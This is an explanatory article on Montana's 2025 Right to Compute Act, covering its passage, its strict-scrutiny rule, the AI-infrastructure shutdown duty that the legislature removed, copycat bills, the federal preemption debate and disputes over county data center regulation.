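# Montana's Right to Compute Act and light-touch AI policy

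## What the Right to Compute Act says and how it was passed

The Montana Right to Compute Act is a 2025 state law that limits how far state and local governments may restrict the ownership and use of computing technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). A government that restricts a lawful use of computers must show that the restriction is necessary and serves an interest of the highest importance. The Act also places one duty on private parties, who must write a policy for managing the risks if they let certain AI systems run power plants, waterworks or similar facilities.

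Montana was the first US state to enact a right-to-compute law. Supporters use "right to compute" for the claim that the rights to property and free expression also protect owning and using computing tools. The Act passed in a busy year for state AI legislation. MultiState, in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), counted 986 AI bills across the 50 states, 48 of them in Montana. While the more ambitious bills elsewhere put duties on companies that make or use AI, Montana's Act mostly puts duties on the governments that might regulate those companies. This makes it a leading example of light-touch policy, which regulates specific harms and otherwise leaves AI alone.

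The Act is in force as of December 2026, but its scope is unsettled. County officials said they did not know what powers over data centers it left them, according to *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026). The first reported lawsuit to invoke the Act is recent. On November 4, 2026, a company called CubCloud AI sued the city of Missoula, according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026).

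### Passage through the legislature

Sen. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, introduced the Act as Senate Bill 212 on January 24, 2025. He had already sponsored state laws protecting genetic information and consumer data (Sagner, *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He told the Daily Montanan that he planned to "open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way" (*Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*).

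The Senate's energy and technology committee heard the bill on January 30, amended it on February 25 and approved it 13–0. The full Senate passed it 50–0 on February 28 and again on March 1. In the House, the Business and Labor Committee approved it 20–0 on March 21. The House floor votes were much closer, at 61–39 on March 27 and 61–38 on March 28. These dates and votes come from the bill history in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025).

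The split was almost entirely by party. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) shows that all 18 Senate Democrats voted for the bill, but only 3 of the 42 House Democrats did. All eight Democrats on the House committee had supported it six days before the first floor vote, so at least five of them switched sides. The Senate committee made the bill's only amendment in February, so a change in wording does not explain the switch, and neither record gives a reason for it.

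Zolnikov presented the bill to the House committee as a right with exceptions. According to Desroches (2025), in *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence*, he said the law would spell out limits, for instance on uses of AI that defraud the public or endanger minors. Desroches dates this testimony to March 19, but the official record puts the hearing on March 13. According to Sagner, Zolnikov also complained in committee that Americans had come to fear technologies they did not understand.

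Gov. Greg Gianforte signed the bill on April 16, 2025, and it took effect immediately as chapter 150 of that year's laws. Some reports, including a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), say he signed it on April 17, possibly because the bill received its chapter number that day.

### The central rule

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is based on two provisions of the Montana constitution. Article II, section 3 protects the right to acquire, possess and protect property, and Article II, section 7 protects freedom of expression. In the Act, the legislature finds that these rights "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources.

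A legislative finding does not amend a constitution. Courts ultimately decide what Article II protects, and a later legislature can repeal the Act or pass a more specific statute that departs from it. Cities and counties must obey state statutes, so the Act binds them whether or not courts accept its constitutional theory. The Act's definition of "government entity" also includes the state and all its branches, but the rule can bind the legislature only if courts agree that the constitution contains a right to compute. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, an essay in favor of the Act, omits this condition when it says that Montana's legislature must now justify its AI laws with evidence.

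A restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest," a test lawyers call strict scrutiny. Courts generally reserve it for the most fundamental rights, such as free speech. MultiState points out that it puts the burden of proof on the government and is very hard to satisfy. Most economic regulation faces rational basis review, which is much easier to meet. Under that test, according to Appleseed AI, a law survives if the judge can think of any reason for it.

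If a city forbade residents to run more than two servers at home, the ordinance would be a "government action" under the Act. The term covers any law, ordinance, rule, policy, condition, test, permit or administrative practice that restricts the common or intended use of computational resources. The city would have to persuade a court that the interest it is protecting, such as neighbors' sleep, is "of the highest order" and that it needs this particular ordinance to protect it. It would probably lose, since a limit on noise would protect the neighbors just as well without restricting quiet servers. The Act is unusually strict about such alternatives. Its definition of a compelling interest includes only interests that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means, so a city with a milder option has no compelling interest.

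The Act defines "computational resources" broadly, as any tool, technology, system or infrastructure, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form," that facilitates computation or the processing, storage, transmission or use of information. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks, cryptography and machine learning. The definition covers phones and data centers and, read literally, even paper notebooks.

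The Act lists four interests that count as compelling:

- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility under AI control develops a risk management policy;
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes (synthetic media that falsely show a person saying or doing something) and other harmful synthetic content;
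- preventing or ending common law nuisances, such as unreasonable noise, that data center buildings and equipment create.

The list is open-ended, so a government can argue for other interests. A listed interest satisfies only one part of the test. A deepfake law, for example, would still have to be necessary and narrowly tailored.

The Act does not apply to federal agencies. One section provides that the Act does not override federal law, which no state statute can do under the US Constitution. Another section preserves patent, copyright and other intellectual property remedies. The central rule does not cover private restrictions, so an employer can still ban chatbots from the office.

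### Does every restriction count?

The Act states its rule twice, in different terms. The findings, in the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-202. Legislative findings* (2025), apply strict scrutiny to "any restrictions" on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes. The operative provision, in the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025), applies it to government actions that restrict this ability, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression."

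That extra clause might only describe what every restriction on computing does, in which case a challenger just has to show that a restriction exists. If it is instead a condition, the challenger must first prove that the particular restriction infringes property or speech rights, and many ordinary regulations would never face strict scrutiny.

The grammar favors the broad reading. A comma followed by "which" normally introduces a description, and the singular verb "infringes" does not agree with "actions," so the clause seems to refer to restricting computing in general. The findings also support this reading, since they treat the use of computers as part of the property and expression rights themselves. But courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and on the broad reading this clause has none. Operative sections also usually take precedence over statements of purpose.

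There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading. A phone is a computational resource, and texting is a common use of it. If the Act covers every restriction on such uses, a city that bans texting while driving must meet the most demanding test in constitutional law. The city would surely pass because road safety is at stake, but a town library that limits laptop use in its reading room might not. It is hard to believe that all 50 senators meant to hold library rules to the same test as censorship.

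Appleseed AI quotes the two versions one after the other as if they were a single rule, and assumes the broad reading. There is no reported court decision on the point. The Act also does not define "citizens'", so it is unclear whether the word covers companies, which are the parties most likely to sue.

### The shutdown duty that the legislature removed

The Act does not include a duty to make sure that humans can switch off any AI that runs critical infrastructure, though many accounts describe this as its second safeguard. The bill that Zolnikov introduced, the first version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), included the duty, but the Senate committee removed it. The table compares the two texts. A "deployer" is a person or organization that uses an AI system. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes a voluntary framework for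 managing AI risks, and ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.

| | Introduced, January 2025 | Enacted, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any AI system that controls a critical infrastructure facility, in whole or in part | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
| Shutdown | Deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No duty |
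| Content of the risk policy | A fallback mechanism, plus a plan for running the facility without the AI | Must be "reasonable" and consider NIST, ISO or other recognized guidance |
| Upkeep | Deployer must implement the policy, test it and review it every year | No duty |
| Timing | No date stated | After deployment, with no deadline |
| Federal plans | No provision | A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough |
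| Interests that can justify a restriction on computing | Public health or safety only | Any interest "of the highest order in protecting the public" |
| Fees on computing | On the list of government actions | Not on the list |

The changes in the last two rows, which concern the central rule, help governments. A city can now defend a restriction on grounds other than health and safety, and the bill no longer expressly targets fees on computing. The amendment therefore relaxed the bill for both deployers and regulators, though deployers gained far more. The requirement that a deployer's policy "considers" the NIST framework is weak, because a deployer can read the framework, decide against most of it and still comply, as long as the resulting policy is reasonable. The Act also cites an AI standard numbered "ISO/IEC 4200," apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001.

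Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed the duty, according to the marked-up copy of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). That copy does not include his reasons, and neither do the accounts of his committee testimony by Desroches and Sagner. Industry objections may have prompted the change, or a worry that switching off an AI system abruptly could itself cause an outage (under the introduced bill, deployers were to consider such disruptions), but both explanations are guesses.

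The amendment had a less visible effect on future regulation. In the introduced bill, the list of compelling interests included ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and take back control. The enacted list replaces that interest with the risk management policy. If a state agency later wanted to require off-switches, an affected company could call the requirement a restriction on the intended use of its software and demand strict scrutiny. The agency would have a good answer, since keeping the power on is plainly an interest of the highest order. But the company could reply that the legislature had already chosen a less restrictive means, the written policy.

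The mistaken reports are easy to explain because the bill's short title was never updated to match its text. LegiScan and the *Capitol Tracker* both still list it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure." Desroches described a return to human control in an emergency as part of the bill a month after the committee had deleted that provision. After the signing, *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, on westernmt.news, wrongly reported that the law included a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews. The Daily Montanan was more accurate in reporting a risk management policy "to fall back on," but the enacted text does not require the policy to contain a fallback. MultiState described the law correctly within days of the signing.

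### An example: AI that balances a power grid

A Montana utility might let an AI system balance its grid. The system would forecast demand, raise or lower generators' output every few seconds, and choose which neighborhoods lose power in a shortage. Would the utility have to write a risk management policy?

The power grid qualifies as critical infrastructure. The Act takes its definition from a trespassing law, the Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025), which covers generating plants, substations, electrical control centers and power lines, along with refineries, dams, water treatment plants, prisons and more. It does not list data centers. In the session that passed the Act, the Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) expanded the definition by adding broadband networks and by covering power lines and most other facilities even if they have no fence or warning sign.

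Whether the duty applies to the software is less clear. The Act covers only systems based on machine learning, so a utility that balances its grid with conventional optimization software has no duty under it. A machine learning system must also be "critical," meaning that its designers and deployers intend it to make a "consequential decision" or to be a substantial factor in one. The Act does not define "consequential decision," but Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination uses the phrase for decisions about matters like jobs, housing and credit. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, grid balancing would fall outside the duty because it does not involve deciding whether a person gets something like a job, housing or credit.

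But that reading would make the section apply to almost nothing, because AI systems that control dams and substations do not decide on loans. A court that wanted the section to have some effect would more likely give the words their ordinary meaning, under which cutting off a neighborhood's electricity in January is consequential.

The utility could still argue that an exclusion applies. A system is not critical if its purpose is to perform a narrow procedural task, and the utility might say that matching supply to demand is such a task. That argument is plausible for the second-by-second adjustments but much less so for choosing whom to disconnect. If the AI only refined a schedule that human operators had already drawn up, the exclusion for improving the result of a completed human activity might apply. If it only produced the demand forecast, it would be doing a preparatory task, which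 the Act also excludes.

Another exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users or make recommendations, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. A chatbot that advises the control room which line to switch off would probably be exempt from the duty, but the exclusion is a poor fit for one that sends the command itself, because it does more than inform users.

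If the duty applies, the utility must develop a policy at some point after the system goes live. An existing plan may already satisfy this duty, because large grid operators write emergency and security plans under federal reliability standards, and the Act accepts "a plan prepared under federal requirements" without specifying that the plan must cover AI.

If the utility doesn't write a policy, it is unclear whether anyone can force it to. The contents page of the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists seven sections: a short title, findings, definitions, the right to compute, the infrastructure duty, intellectual property and federal law. None of them appoints a regulator, sets a penalty or gives anyone a right to sue. The duty might matter after an accident, when an injured customer could cite the missing policy as evidence of negligence.

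The Act's place in the code does not fill the gap. The legislature put it in Title 2, chapter 10, which deals with state agency actions that affect private property, and instructed that the provisions of that chapter apply to it. The older part of the chapter provides a remedy. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-112. Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025) lets an owner ask a court to strike down an agency action that skipped a required procedure, and recover attorney fees if the suit succeeds. But the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-103. Definitions* (2025) limits that part to executive agencies of the state and to real property, meaning land, buildings and water rights, so it does not cover a city ordinance or a rule about laptops. At most, it might help a landowner whose data center project a state environmental agency had blocked. It allows suits only against the government, so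 it cannot be used against a utility that never wrote its policy.

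## The case for a right to compute, its spread and the federal preemption debate

Advocates of the Act mostly defend its central rule and say little about its infrastructure duty. In Montana they include Zolnikov and Kendall Cotton, who founded and runs the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas and writes the newsletter Appleseed AI, is a prominent ally outside the state. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Cotton (2026) discussed why other states might copy Montana. Frazier is also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, whose staff promote similar bills around the country, so some of the movement's advocates are less independent of each other than they look.

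### Computing as property and speech

Zolnikov bases his case for a right to compute on property rights. In American Thinker's *Montana* (2025), he says people should be free to innovate "as long as you're not crossing my property lines." He used the same principle to defend his law giving Montanans ownership of their online data, because he sees privacy and the right to compute as both protecting people's control over what they own.

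Other supporters rely more on free speech. RightToCompute.ai, a volunteer campaign with technical support from the Dubai startup Haltia.AI, calls a computer "a technological extension of the human capacity to think" in a press release that the Journal of Cyber Policy published. Appleseed AI makes the more practical argument that people use AI systems to write, do research, design things and start businesses, so a law about who may use these systems also affects what people can say and sell.

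In *Right to Compute Explained*, Abundance Institute staff members Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. Such a rule would restrict a tool before anyone had misused it. They cite a real proposal, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and concede that its computing thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers. But they worry that a legislature can lower such a threshold once it exists.

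One objection is that state and federal constitutions already protect property and speech. Barkley and Chinault reply that people often need to spell out an implicit right once a new technology becomes a target for regulation. Montana's own history partly supports the objection. Gianforte signed a ban on TikTok in 2023, as a reader pointed out in a comment on westernmt.news' report on the Act, and a federal judge blocked it before it took effect, partly on First Amendment grounds, without needing a right-to-compute law. But free speech protections apply more clearly to a ban on a social network than to a limit on the size of a home server, so the Act might add real protection against such a limit.

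That extra protection would have to come mainly from property rights, which are a weak basis for strict scrutiny. Governments routinely zone land and enforce building codes without meeting that test. Supporters need another reason to protect a server more than a house. Free expression might provide one for a laptop, but it is less convincing for a warehouse of servers that a company rents out.

The Act also protects computing only "for lawful purposes," and it is unclear how much that phrase limits the protection. American Thinker reports that some people call the Act a "digital Second Amendment" because it protects work on 3D-printed gun parts. If the legislature banned those parts, the state could argue that printing them was no longer a lawful purpose. Courts would probably reject this argument for a ban on computing itself, because otherwise any restriction would make the computing it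 covered unlawful and so escape review. They would have more reason to accept it if the state banned the parts regardless of how people made them.

### A higher bar for new rules

Appleseed AI explains the case for strict scrutiny with a story. A boss orders his sales staff to write to customers by hand, with no evidence that this helps. When an employee appeals, the vice president finds the employee's evidence persuasive but upholds the policy for reasons she thought up herself, such as better writing and fewer emails. The newsletter argues that courts treat most economic laws this way under rational basis review, so a state could restrict AI on a hunch. Strict scrutiny would force lawmakers to collect evidence and consider milder options.

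Zolnikov thinks such hunches are common. He told American Thinker that many new state technology laws come from people who "hear the negatives, and don't see all the benefits." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, says in the institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty" under a right to compute.

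Supporters say a right to compute still allows regulation. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of state legislators that publishes model bills, promotes the right nationally. In *State AI Policy Toolkit*, ALEC's guide for lawmakers, Morabito (2026) warns against mistaking it for "a blank check for technology companies." The James Madison Institute (2025) argues that such a law forbids broad bans on tools while leaving governments free to act against fraud, harassment and safety risks. Barkley and Chinault point out that a driver who breaks a traffic law while following Google Maps still gets the ticket.

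Evidence of harm tends to arrive after the harm. A government can easily show that a rule against fraud is "demonstrably necessary," but it would struggle to show this for a rule about AI systems that nobody has built yet. In the Act's preamble, the Montana Legislature notes industry leaders' fear that some powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety."

Supporters could answer that unnecessary rules also do harm, which is easy to miss because nobody sees the products that companies never built. Both sides have a point, and I think the disagreement is mostly about whether mistakes are reversible. Waiting for evidence is sensible if a state can fix a problem after it appears, but if some AI accidents would be catastrophic, waiting could be much worse than passing a few needless rules.

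This argument also doesn't match the statute. Appleseed AI criticizes careless state legislatures, but Montana's Act most clearly binds cities, counties and state agencies.

### Legal certainty and investment

The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026), from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, claims that a right to compute makes a state "a magnet for innovators, entrepreneurs, and investors." The reasoning is that a data center is expensive and hard to move, so its owner wants some assurance that the city will not restrict it after construction. Barkley and Chinault similarly expect investors to prefer clear rules to officials' shifting discretion.

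The Frontier Institute made this argument before the Act existed. Its 2024 report, which American Thinker summarizes, called recognizing the right a major step toward making Montana a data center hub. The report also listed the state's cool, dry climate, low risk of natural disasters and existing fiber-optic lines as advantages. These would attract developers anyway, so a new project in Montana alone is not evidence that the Act works. Neither American Thinker nor Barkley and Chinault give figures for investment the Act brought in.

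So far, the Act has not produced much certainty either, as the Missoula lawsuit and the confusion Vanderby reported among county officials suggest. Court rulings could eventually settle what the Act means, but a later legislature could still amend or repeal it, and Montana's next regular session is in 2027. A company planning to run a data center for 20 years can't count on the Act lasting that long. A constitutional amendment would be more durable, and a New Hampshire legislator had proposed one before Zolnikov introduced his bill.

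### ALEC's model act and the bills in other states

Rep. Keith Ammon, a Republican, introduced the New Hampshire amendment, CACR 6, in January 2025. It would have forbidden laws that "unreasonably burden" the right to use computers. That sounds like an easier test for governments to meet than strict scrutiny, but legislators could not have repealed the amendment on their own. A House committee opposed it 17–0, and the House killed it on January 7, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *CACR 6* (2025).

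The other bills are ordinary statutes, which ALEC has made easy to copy by adopting a model *Right to Compute Act*. It did so after Gianforte signed Montana's act in April 2025 and by February 2026, when Morabito's guide promoted the model. Morabito writes that Montana's law "helped inspire" the model, and the wording supports this. ALEC's text has the four compelling interests from Montana's final text, not the list in the bill that Zolnikov introduced, and it repeats the ungrammatical "infringes" in the central rule.

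R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls ALEC's model bill "essentially identical" to Montana's law. This is true of the central rule but not of the infrastructure provisions. Montana removed the duty to be able to shut down AI systems and kept a weaker duty to write a risk management policy. ALEC's model has neither duty. It lists such policies as a compelling government interest, so a state that passed it could still require them, but only through another law.

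Montana's law does not require human oversight. Barkley and Chinault write that the leading proposals combine a right to compute with infrastructure safeguards, often including human oversight, and that Montana's law "does exactly this," which makes the movement sound more cautious than it is.

| Bill | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | Statute | Enacted; in force since April 2025 |
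| New Hampshire CACR 6 | Constitutional amendment | Failed in the House, January 2026 |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Statute | Failed; passed the House, but the Senate sent it to interim study in May 2026 |
| Ohio H.B. 392 | Statute | No enactment reported; had a committee hearing by spring 2026 |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | Statute | No enactment reported; introduced by spring 2026 |

The Ohio and South Carolina entries rely on Barkley and Chinault, whose list of states does not include Idaho. The two-year legislative terms in Ohio and South Carolina end in 2026, so sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed. About 20 months after Montana acted, the idea has attracted plenty of interest, but no other state is known to have enacted a similar law.

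New Hampshire came closest. Ammon's HB 1124 won a 15–0 committee vote and passed the House by voice vote on March 11, 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). At a hearing, he had an AI tool testify aloud, which Barkley and Chinault think may have been a national first. Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* reported that the House rejected several proposed safeguards for AI and data centers in the week it passed the bill. But the Senate sent the bill to interim study on May 14, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

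New Hampshire's HB 1124 relies on the state's constitutional right to privacy as well as on property and expression, according to the text in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). Privacy may be a better foundation for personal computing, since people keep so much of their private lives on their devices. Montana's Act does not cite the right to privacy, even though Montana's constitution forbids infringing it without a compelling state interest.

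New Hampshire's bill may also state the central rule more clearly. As Barkley and Chinault describe it, the bill applies strict scrutiny to restrictions on lawful computing, without the added condition that they infringe property and speech rights. If so, it would avoid the ambiguity in Montana's operative clause and leave courts less room to exempt ordinary regulations.

### Why preemption divides supporters of light-touch policy

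Montana's Act does not help a Montana company that sells software in a state with strict AI laws, but federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could. In 2025, executives from Montana, Idaho and Washington asked Congress to suspend state AI regulation for this reason. "What's permissible AI use in Montana may violate Washington state law," they wrote, according to westernmt.news' *Mountain West Leaders to Congress*. They argued that large technology companies can afford lawyers to deal with conflicting rules, but small ones cannot.

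Some of the Act's supporters want both a right to compute and federal preemption of state AI laws. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* favors a federal moratorium on state AI laws and also recommends right-to-compute bills to state lawmakers. Americans for Prosperity supported Montana's bill and later organized a coalition letter in favor of targeted, temporary preemption, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. If the goal is less regulation of AI, the two policies complement each other, because Congress would block strict state laws and a right to compute would limit the governments that could still regulate.

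A right to compute and federal preemption are harder to reconcile for people who also want states to make their own decisions. The moratorium in the 2025 federal budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems for ten years. The Reason Foundation notes that it exempted generally applicable laws, so a state could still have prosecuted AI-assisted fraud under its ordinary fraud statute. But it would not have replaced the suspended state laws with federal AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says much of the debate confused such a ban with ordinary preemption, and concludes that universal preemption is "likely unnecessary for now."

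The moratorium would probably have spared the Act's central rule, because it limits governments and does not regulate AI. Montana's narrower AI laws were more at risk. Zolnikov planned to protect computing in general and then restrict particular harms, and a moratorium could have blocked those restrictions. Shapiro (2025) reports in *Big Beautiful Bill Would Block State AI Regulation for 10 Years* that Rep. Braxton Mitchell, a Montana Republican, objected that the moratorium undermined his law limiting government use of AI, though he supported "99%" of the budget bill.

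Preemption is also risky for anyone who wants light regulation to last. A national rule could be strict, and federal law overrides Montana's Act. If a future Congress required licenses for powerful computers and barred states from adopting different rules, Montanans could not use the Act to resist.

In the Senate, the moratorium's supporters tried to save it by offering concessions. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about how it would affect state laws on children's safety and privacy, and negotiated a version that would last five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

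President Trump tried another route in December 2025 with an executive order calling for a national framework that would "forbid state laws that conflict" with federal policy. According to Morabito, the order also directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and singles out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. Montana's Act is an unlikely target because it serves the administration's aim of limiting AI regulation.

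As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted a general ban on state AI laws, but the disagreement over who should regulate AI continues. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) reads the Senate vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium but finds "persistent structural pressures" toward central control.

### Where Montana's politicians stand

Zolnikov has expressed frustration with Congress, but he does not appear to have endorsed or opposed a specific preemption bill. According to Shapiro, Zolnikov called the moratorium "kind of a Catch-22" because federal lawmakers refused to regulate AI and did not want states to do it either. In the American Thinker interview, he said he saw a benefit in having 50 states experiment but complained that many of the experiments were hostile to technology.

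Sen. Barry Usher, a Montana Republican, joined Republican lawmakers from other states at a press conference against the moratorium, according to MacKenzie in *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*. Montana's state senators, including Usher, had all voted for the Right to Compute Act earlier that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicized the press conference, campaigned to keep state AI laws in force.

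The Frontier Institute does not appear to have taken a public position on preemption, and Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has not taken a clear one. Knudsen did not join the letter against preemption that 36 attorneys general sent in November 2025, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. His absence is weak evidence that he favors preemption, because Arkansas's attorney general, who had praised the removal of the moratorium, didn't join either.

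Montana's US senators, Steve Daines and Tim Sheehy, both voted to remove the moratorium, as the 99–1 tally implies. Their votes are weak evidence of their views, since Sen. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it once the deal had failed. None of Montana's members of Congress responded to requests for comment on the proposal, according to Shapiro, and neither senator appears to have published a detailed position since.

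## The case against: local control of data centers and the first lawsuit

Some Montana legislators objected in 2025 when Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. County officials now have a similar complaint about the legislature. They say the Right to Compute Act has left them unsure whether they can regulate data centers, which most Montana voters do not want nearby.

### Who benefits from the Act

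The restrictions that local governments want mostly concern data centers. No Montana town is known to have tried to restrict laptops or home servers, the examples supporters often use to defend the Act. The Act applies the same test to limits on one home server and limits on a campus of several thousand acres, so critics can argue that it mainly protects large developers. Those developers are also best able to use the Act, because challenging an ordinance takes lawyers, money and time.

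The Northern Plains Resource Council, a Montana conservation group, complains in *Press Pause on Data Centers* that local control has weakened and that developers "don't have any rules they have to follow." The second claim is exaggerated, since existing environmental and building laws still apply unless a court strikes them down. The first company to sue under the Act, CubCloud AI, is a local business.

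### Deterring local regulation

Critics also argue that the Act can block a regulation without anyone going to court. In August 2025, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center near Broadview, a small town in Yellowstone County. Residents who were worried about water and electricity rates quickly asked the county to stop it. Mark Morse, who chairs the county commission, told Vanderby a year later, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

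A county in this position has good reasons to wait. If it adopts a limit and the developer sues, the county must prove that the limit was necessary, and nobody can yet predict how a court will read the Act, so it is cheaper to let another county go first. But waiting favors the developer. By September 2026, Quantica had started building roads and preparing wells, although it had not found a technology company to buy the facility (Tollefson, 2026, *Broadview area data center sees first phase of construction*).

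The Act may not be the only reason for Yellowstone County's inaction. Kassi Solberg, a Broadview resident who leads the opposition to the project, told the Missoula Current that the commissioners had suggested a temporary zoning ordinance to pause construction. She said the commissioners did not act when she submitted signatures from landowners near the site.

Missoula County, which is subject to the same Act, did adopt a one-year data center moratorium. Its commissioners approved the measure on July 9, 2026, stopping construction and expansion while planners write new rules. The vote was unanimous, according to Amestoy (2026) in *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*. The county can extend the moratorium for another year, according to Inside Climate News' *Montana County Seeks Pause on AI Data Centers*.

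A proposal by the Idaho company Krambu for an old mill site in Bonner had prompted the moratorium, but the project collapsed days before the vote when the property's owner withdrew his support. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) puts the project at up to 29 megawatts, while Inside Climate News puts it at about 7.

Missoula County's moratorium weakens the claim that the Act leaves every county unable to restrict data centers. It offers less evidence that such restrictions would survive a developer's legal challenge, since no lawsuit against the moratorium has been reported.

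### Does the Act cover zoning?

The Act never mentions zoning, but its definition of government actions in the Montana Code Annotated includes ordinances and permits. A zoning rule that keeps a data center off a site stops the owner from using servers there. The Act's list of compelling interests mentions nuisances from "physical datacenter infrastructure," which also suggests that the Act covers such rules. The legislature would have had little reason to mention these nuisances otherwise.

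A city could reply that zoning regulates land. If the city allows data centers in some districts but not others, a company can still compute there, just not at every site. US courts let cities restrict where adult theaters operate, even though the First Amendment protects them, under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The city's argument is much weaker if it excludes data centers from every district.

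An earlier Montana law is far more explicit. In 2023, the legislature protected digital asset mining, which uses computers to process cryptocurrency transactions in return for payment. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) forbids cities and counties to:

- impose requirements on mining businesses that they do not also impose on data centers;
- keep a mining business out of an area zoned for industrial use;
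- prevent people from mining at home, except through existing noise ordinances.

It also allows mining businesses that were operating by May 2, 2023, to continue despite later zoning changes.

A county attorney can tell from that law that a ban on mining in an industrial zone is illegal. The Act doesn't provide that certainty, because it sets only a test that a court must apply to each restriction. A city could use this contrast to argue that the legislature knows how to limit zoning and did not do so in the Act. A developer could answer that the Act expressly covers ordinances and permits, and that a general rule does not need to name every kind of ordinance.

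The two laws could also treat similar facilities differently. If a city banned data centers from its industrial zones and a court upheld the ban, the city would still have to allow cryptocurrency mines there, even though both are noisy warehouses full of computers.

### Noise, water and power

If the Act covers zoning, cities and counties will probably rely on the listed interest in actions that "prevent or abate common law nuisances." A nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with the public's rights. Loud cooling fans and fumes from backup generators fit that description well. Because the interest includes preventing nuisances, a county can act before residents are disturbed.

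Limits on water use are harder to justify as nuisance control than limits on noise. A data center that dried up a neighbor's well might be a nuisance, but a general worry about the county's supply in a drought is not obviously one. Higher electricity bills are even harder to treat as a nuisance, since they come from demand for power, not from physical interference with the neighbors' land. The Act's list of interests is open-ended, so a county could argue that protecting water or affordable power is another interest of the highest order, but it would have to win that argument, which it would not need to make for noise.

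State law required Missoula County to identify an emergency before adopting temporary zoning. The county's resolution cites noise, vibration, heat, air quality, water and energy use, but its planning director, Karen Hughes, said the emergency was mainly about energy and water consumption, according to Drew. This is a problem for the county because the nuisance exception covers those harms least clearly.

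### A ban compared with a noise limit

A city that wants to protect residents from the hum of cooling fans could ban data centers or limit their noise at the property line to, say, 50 decibels at night. The table applies the test in the Montana Code Annotated to both options, assuming that the Act covers zoning.

| Question | Total ban | Decibel limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it restrict the use of computational resources? | Yes | Perhaps not, since a quiet data center can compute as much as it likes |
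| Is the interest compelling? | Probably not: noise is a listed concern, but the city could control it with a milder rule | Yes, unless an even milder rule would work |
| Is the measure demonstrably necessary? | The city would have to show that every data center would cause a nuisance | The city would need evidence that louder equipment disturbs neighbors |
| Is it narrowly tailored? | No, because it excludes quiet facilities | Yes, if equipment can realistically meet the limit |
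| Likely result | The city loses | The city wins |

If the city set a noise limit that no cooling system could meet, a court would probably treat it as an unlawful ban. A limit that applied to every business would be legally safer because it would not single out computing.

A moratorium is somewhere in between. While it lasts, it blocks quiet and loud projects alike, so a developer could argue that the county should have judged each application separately. The county's best answer is that it had no suitable rules to judge them by and needed a limited time to write some. That answer gets weaker if the county extends the moratorium without making progress on the rules.

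In November 2026, Missoula County's commissioners accepted a study of data centers' impacts and told staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). The study might also help the county in court, because the Right to Compute Act requires evidence that a restriction is necessary.

### The CubCloud AI lawsuit

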